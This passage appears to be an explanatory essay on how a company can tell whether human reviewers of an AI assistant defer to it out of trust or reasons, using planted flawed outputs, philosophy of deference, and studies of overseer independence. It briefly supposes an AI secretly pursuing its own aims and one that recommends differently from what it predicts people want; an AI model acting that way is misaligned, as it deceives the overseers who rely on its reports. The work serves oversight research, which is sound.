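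Small samples can hide a real improvement. With 300 verdicts on sound outputs and 300 on flawed ones in each period, the 95% interval for the change in discrimination is about 0.33 either way, before allowing for differences between reviewers or items. Results for individual reviewers are also unreliable. Someone who sees ten flawed outputs in each period might accept three before and five after by chance. The calculation also assumes that impressions of sound and flawed outputs vary equally. If they don't, a change of threshold can look like a change in discrimination.

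Reviewers shouldn't find out which outputs were flawed until the check is over, because feedback changes how much people rely on an AI. The company must also keep the planted outputs from reaching customers.

### When there is no correct answer

Nobody can plant a flawed output if people reasonably disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, how much risk a tenant should take to recover a deposit is partly a question of values. The company can still plant faults that matter whatever a reviewer's values are, such as an invented legal deadline or a recommendation that contradicts the paragraph above it. If reviewers caught these, it would show that they still read carefully, but not that their value judgements are their own.

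A closer test is to plant flawed *arguments*. The company gives some reviewers a strong argument that tenants should take a certain risk, and others a weak argument for the same conclusion, one that is circular or relies on an irrelevant fact. Both versions name the assistant as the source. Suppose the strong argument moves newcomers' verdicts by 10 points and the weak one by 2, while both move the experienced reviewers' verdicts by 10. The experienced reviewers are then responding to something other than the quality of the argument. This could be trust, but it could also be a good mood, since happy people tend to distinguish less between strong and weak arguments. Repeating the test without naming the assistant would help to separate the two.

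The company might also compare the reviewers' verdicts with those of a panel that has never used the assistant and has plenty of time to discuss each item. A difference wouldn't by itself show that the reviewers are wrong, because they may have learned something the panel hasn't thought of. The company should therefore show the panel the reviewers' reasons and see whether the panel changes its mind.

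### Reading the four results together

The order of the checks matters because each can affect the next. The company should hide the source and plant flawed outputs first, since neither is likely to change what reviewers think. Asking reviewers for their reasons can lead them to form new ones, and lowering trust is meant to alter verdicts, so those checks should come third and fourth. If there are enough reviewers, the company could use a different random group for each check.

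The company also shouldn't treat the four results as independent evidence, because they come from the same people. If reviewers suspect they are being tested, they may take more care throughout, which would make them look less deferential on every check than they are in daily work.

| Source hidden | Trust lowered | Reasons applied to new cases | Flawed outputs planted | Most likely explanation |
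| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift disappears | Verdicts return | Reviewers side with the AI against their own reasons | Threshold fell, discrimination unchanged | Trust |
| Shift remains | Verdicts stay | Reviewers follow their reasons | Discrimination improved | Reasons |
| Shift remains | Verdicts return | Reviewers side with the AI | Threshold fell, discrimination unchanged | Trust, with reviewers guessing the AI's view |
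| Shift remains | Verdicts stay | Reviewers side with the AI | Threshold fell, discrimination unchanged | Trust that the bad news didn't reduce |
| Shift shrinks | Some verdicts return | Reviewers follow their reasons in most cases | Threshold fell, discrimination improved | Both trust and reasons |
| Shift remains | Verdicts return | Reviewers follow their reasons | Discrimination improved | Real reasons that reviewers doubt once they doubt the AI |
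| Shift remains | Verdicts stay | Reviewers follow their reasons | Discrimination unchanged or worse | A poor principle, or a justification left over from earlier trust |
| Shift remains | Verdicts stay | Reviewers accept more, whatever their reasons or the AI favour | Threshold fell, discrimination unchanged | Good mood or familiarity |

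## What to do when trust explains the shift

If the checks suggest that reviewers agree with the assistant more because they trust it more, the company still doesn't know whether they are wrong to do so. An assistant that is right more often than its reviewers may deserve the extra trust.

### The case for following a better judge

Baril's *Epistemic Authority* reviews the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, which makes a strong case for deference. Zagzebski argues that when someone counts as an authority for a person on some subject, the authority's belief replaces that person's other reasons rather than adding to them. This replacement, called *preemption*, is justified if the person conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to give her true beliefs, or beliefs that survive her own later reflection, than working things out herself. Zagzebski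 counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an AI with a good record could presumably qualify.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out the main argument for preemption, which comes from Joseph Raz. Suppose a reviewer is right about 75% of items and the assistant about 90%. If she always follows the assistant, she will be right 90% of the time. If she only gives its view extra weight, she will still overrule it on some items, and on those she keeps her old error rate. Zagzebski compares this with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

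Lackey replies that a person can do better still by following the authority except when she is certain it is wrong. Suppose the reviewer is certain about one item in ten and right on 99% of those. If she follows the assistant on the rest, she will be right on 90.9% of all items. She can't do this if the assistant's view has replaced her own reasons, because she needs those reasons to notice when its advice is absurd. Lackey also points out that someone who stops gathering evidence will have little to fall back on if she later rejects the authority, as an overseer would if her AI turned out to be faulty.

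Lackey would treat an expert as an adviser whose word is evidence to weigh. The odds model already works this way. At r = 0.9 the multiplier is 9, so a reviewer accepts a favoured item unless her own probability is below 10%. In practice, then, Lackey's reviewer and Zagzebski's would give the same verdict on most items. (Hexsel defends a version of preemption that also allows disagreement with an authority, in a limited range of cases.)

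Lackey suggests that we can judge advisers partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen, even when we can't tell who is right. That seems risky with an AI, since a developer can train a model to be clear and patient without making its advice any better.

If the aim is for reviewers to hold true beliefs, drifting toward an accurate assistant isn't necessarily a fault. It depends on whether they have good evidence that the assistant is accurate on the items they are reviewing.

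### What deference loses on moral questions

Moral questions may be different. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Many people feel something is wrong with simply believing its answers, even if the app is reliable.

Howell distinguishes several kinds of deference. A reviewer who takes the assistant's word for a legal deadline defers on a fact, which seems harmless. It is more troubling if she lets the assistant work out what her own values imply in a complicated dispute. It is worst if she takes the values themselves from the assistant, such as how much a tenant's peace of mind matters compared with money.

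Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that deference can provide moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding. Someone who understands why a piece of advice is wrong can explain the reason in her own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case, and these abilities take practice. Hills also argues that a person who does the right thing only because someone told her to isn't acting for the reasons that make it right.

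Howell thinks a person can be admirable without moral understanding, and gives the example of Ursula, who reliably does and feels the right thing but can't explain why. He thinks the problem with a moral belief taken from someone else is that it may have little connection to a person's feelings, motives and other beliefs. For example, a reviewer might accept the assistant's view that a threatening letter to a tenant is wrong, yet not be bothered by the next such letter.

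Neither philosopher rules out deferring to others. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it and would do better to take women's word for it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a short reply to Hills's view, accepts that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, but denies that people would understand more if they ignored reliable testimony. Hills herself allows that relying on testimony could be a first step toward judging well.

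The reviewers' ability to judge the next case matters more to the company than their moral character. A reviewer who copies the right verdict on today's 120 items may not know what to do when a new version of the assistant gives an unfamiliar kind of bad advice.

### An overseer's verdict is supposed to be a check

Neither of these debates settles what the company should do, because it wants reviewers' opinions to be informative as well as correct. It already knows which side the assistant favours on all 120 items, so a reviewer who copies the assistant tells the company nothing new, even when the assistant is right.

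Howell gives the example of a top physicist who accepts a colleague's solution to a major problem without checking the work. The physicist may end up with the right answer, but anyone who took his agreement as confirmation would be mistaken. Lackey similarly argues that jurors would be largely superfluous if they had to accept whatever an expert witness said.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. An overseer is right 75% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. She will agree with 675 of its right answers (75% of 900) and 25 of its wrong ones (25% of 100). So when the two agree, they are right about 96% of the time (675 of 700). The table compares her with an overseer who defers on a random 40% of items and one who always defers.

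| Out of 1,000 items | Never defers | Defers on 40% | Always defers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreements with the AI | 700 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Share of agreements that are correct | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| AI errors she objects to | 75 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Right answers she objects to | 225 of 900 | 135 of 900 | 0 of 900 |

The independent overseer is less accurate than the AI, and three-quarters of her objections are mistaken, so the company shouldn't let her overrule the AI. But it could send the 300 disputed items to an expert panel. If the panel is right about 95% of them, the company ends up with 960 right answers, compared with 900 from following the AI alone. This would take 300 extra expert reviews.

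A company may be able to defer to an assistant and still keep a check on it. When a reviewer disagrees with the assistant, she may reasonably believe that it is probably right. She should still record the verdict she would have given without it, and leave the company to combine her verdict with the assistant's.

If she weighs the assistant's view herself, the company may count it twice. She thinks the item on tenants has a 35% chance of being acceptable. If the assistant approves it and is right 90% of the time, her odds rise ninefold, from 0.54 to 4.85, or about 83%. If she reports 83% as her own view and the company multiplies the odds by 9 again, it will think the advice is about 98% likely to be acceptable.

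An overseer's independence is useful only if she has some skill at the task. If she decided by coin toss, she would object to half of the AI's errors but also to half of its right answers, so her agreement would add no evidence that an answer was right.

### When more agreement adds no evidence

Bowkis and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in assessing whether an AI is safe. They imagine ten research papers that all suggest a new AI isn't secretly pursuing its own aims. The papers look reassuring when treated as independent, but they could all be wrong if they rest on the same false assumption about how AI systems work. Such shared errors can come from the AI systems that produce the research, from biases that human reviewers share, or from common methods.

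The company could make the same mistake with a panel of overseers. If two independent overseers, each right 75% of the time, both agree with the AI in the last example, the odds that all three are right are 9 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, which leaves about a 1% chance of error. But if both overseers are deferring to the AI, the chance of error is still 10%. With five overseers, the company would put the chance of error at about 0.05%, but it would still be 10% if all five were deferring.

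Overseers can be less independent than they look even if they never defer to the AI. Suppose an overseer is still right on 75% of questions overall but on only 40% of those the AI gets wrong, because the same confident phrasing misleads them both. She then catches 40 of the AI's 100 errors, and when the two agree, they are right about 92% of the time.

Reviewers' verdicts can also become less independent when they learn from the assistant. If 30 reviewers accept a principle from the assistant after thinking it over, they have reasons for their verdicts, but they will probably all make the same mistake where the principle is wrong. The company therefore shouldn't count their agreement as 30 separate pieces of evidence for the principle.

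### From a record on spreadsheets to trust on values

An AI's good record on spreadsheets is a reason to trust it on similar tasks, because reviewers can check the totals. But Lackey cites Sarah McGrath's argument that we have no uncontroversial way of checking who gets moral questions right.

Howell thinks this problem is less severe than it looks. Someone who judges certain moral questions well can use them to test an adviser, then defer to the adviser on others. We also trust many scientists whose work we can't evaluate.

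But an assistant that does well on easy moral questions may not do well on hard ones. It could get every uncontroversial case right by repeating what most people say, which wouldn't help where people disagree. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training AI for research. Developers can train a model on tasks they can check and hope it also does well on those they can't, but they can't directly measure whether it does. To find out, they would need either a detailed understanding of how abilities generalise or a better way to judge the hard tasks.

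The company could start by separating questions of fact, such as whether a tenant is likely to lose a deposit, from questions of value, such as how much risk is worth taking. The assistant can build up a track record on the deposit question, since its answers can partly be checked against what happened.

For questions of value, the company could test whether the assistant can predict what people would think after careful reflection. Suppose the company gives 12 people who have never used the assistant a day to discuss 40 disputed cases, with the relevant facts and arguments from both sides. The assistant predicts the group's final majority verdict on each case. If it is right about 36 cases, while the group's first majority verdicts matched its final ones in only 26, reviewers with similar values have some reason to trust the assistant on cases like these. This resembles Zagzebski's idea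 that an authority's beliefs should survive one's own reflection.

Even then, the company would only know that the assistant can predict these people's views. It would need a separate test for people with other values, and neither test would show that either group was right. The assistant might also predict a group's views accurately but recommend something else, so the company should compare the assistant's recommendations with its predictions.

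The 12 people must be newcomers because the assistant may have shaped how exposed reviewers judge its values. Lackey raises this kind of problem in an objection to Zagzebski. A member of an extremist group may still endorse the group's teachings after reflecting on them, because the group has shaped how she reflects. Eight weeks with a friendly assistant is a much milder influence, but the company would have the same problem if it asked exposed reviewers whether the assistant's values still seemed right to them.

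### Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's

The simplest way to protect an overseer's independence is to record her verdict before she sees the AI's. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) show the value and limits of this step in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 UK freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, then revised their estimate after seeing an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research.

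GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants ended up right 73% or 74% of the time, no better than if they had copied its answers. The figure depended on whether they also got research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer.

Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Some participants said they took the AI to be correct because they had found nothing to contradict it. However, nobody researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer first, so we can't tell how often a web search alone would have led people to the same mistakes.

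In this experiment, the bias ran toward the AI's answer even though participants had recorded their own estimates first. The opposite could also happen, since a reviewer who has committed herself to "unacceptable" may look for reasons to stick with it. The company should therefore keep the first verdict as its independent check and not let a later one replace it. If a first verdict takes two minutes, 120 items will take each reviewer four hours.

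Experienced reviewers may know what the assistant thinks before they see its verdict. Recchia and colleagues warn that merely believing one knows an AI's answer could bias a judge, though they didn't test this.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. The researchers suggest that people may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

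This strategy can produce high accuracy without real oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of questions and guesses the rest, which makes her right 70% of the time. A model is also right 70% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on the rest, she will be right 82% of the time, but she will catch none of its errors on the questions she copies. As questions get harder, she will know fewer answers and contribute less.

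### Feedback, rotation and second opinions

Feedback on items with known answers can match reviewers' trust to the assistant's real record, but if that record is good, it will also teach them to defer. The company should therefore not reward accuracy alone. It should score reviewers on how many planted errors they catch and how many sound outputs they wrongly reject. Experts have to prepare the items, and the method doesn't reach disputed questions of value. (Counter-explanations and pauses can help with single decisions, but they don't restore verdicts that have already drifted.)

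Another option is to rotate overseers so that nobody works with one assistant for long. Newcomers won't have built up months of trust or know the assistant's leanings as well. But they probably won't be fully independent either, given the evidence that people rely heavily on AI from the start. The company would also lose people who have learned to spot subtle faults. Moving reviewers to a different AI may help less, since opinions of one AI can affect opinions of others. A reasonable compromise might be to keep most of the experienced staff and add a small panel that never uses the assistant outside its reviewing work.

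When verdicts have already shifted, the company can ask people who haven't been exposed to the assistant to judge those items again. It shouldn't choose only items whose verdicts moved toward the assistant, because regression to the mean would exaggerate the drift. It should also include a random sample of unchanged items, because reviewers may have stopped checking verdicts on which they and the assistant always agreed. Judging everything again would be safest, but with thousands of items the company may have to start with those where a mistake could do the most harm.

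Reporting old and new verdicts side by side takes less work. For one piece of advice about withholding rent, the record might show that 11 of 30 reviewers accepted it before working with the assistant and 19 did afterward, while the comparison group stayed at 12. Anyone who uses the verdicts can then see that the increase in approval is recent and came only from reviewers who had worked with the assistant. This doesn't settle which verdict is right, and a manager in a hurry may pick the more convenient one, so the company should decide in advance which set to use for training and for release.

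### Deciding about the sixty reviewers

In the original case, only the exposed group's 3,600 second-round verdicts are in doubt.

If trust caused the shift, the company should leave those 3,600 verdicts out of training and approval decisions, which still leaves it 10,800 others. If the assistant is a good judge, the old verdicts may be less accurate than the new ones, but the company can add the assistant's view separately and weight it according to the assistant's record. The 30 exposed reviewers may have behaved sensibly, and they can go on judging items with known flaws while people who weren't exposed take over the questions of value.

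If reasons caused the shift, the company should keep the new verdicts after testing the principle behind them. It could give the comparison group the principle and the best available objection to it, without naming the assistant. If most of the group accept the principle after discussion, the company should add it to the reviewers' guidelines and have the older verdicts it affects judged again. If the group splits, there is a real disagreement about what counts as good advice, and the company should report both sets of verdicts and decide openly which standard to apply.

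When the result is mixed, the company should decide item by item. Even if it knows that trust caused half of the shift, it doesn't know which of the changed verdicts to throw out. Suppose a sound principle covers 20 of the 60 undiscussed items. The company can provisionally keep the new verdicts on those 20 and return to the old ones on the other 40 until people without exposure to the AI have judged them. Trust may have affected the 20 as well, so the same people should judge a few of those as a test.

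If the company can't tell what caused the shift, it may still be able to limit the damage. The exposed group's 360 extra matches with the assistant come to an average of three of the 30 reviewers per item. If the company goes by majority verdicts, the outcome will change only where the reviewers were closely divided. If that happened on 14 of the 120 items, experts who haven't used the assistant could judge those 14 in a day or two.

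Until they do, the company shouldn't treat the extra agreement as evidence that the assistant has improved. For advice on medication, it should approve only what both the old and the new majority support. For household budgets, where a mistake might cost someone a few dollars, it could reasonably use either majority.
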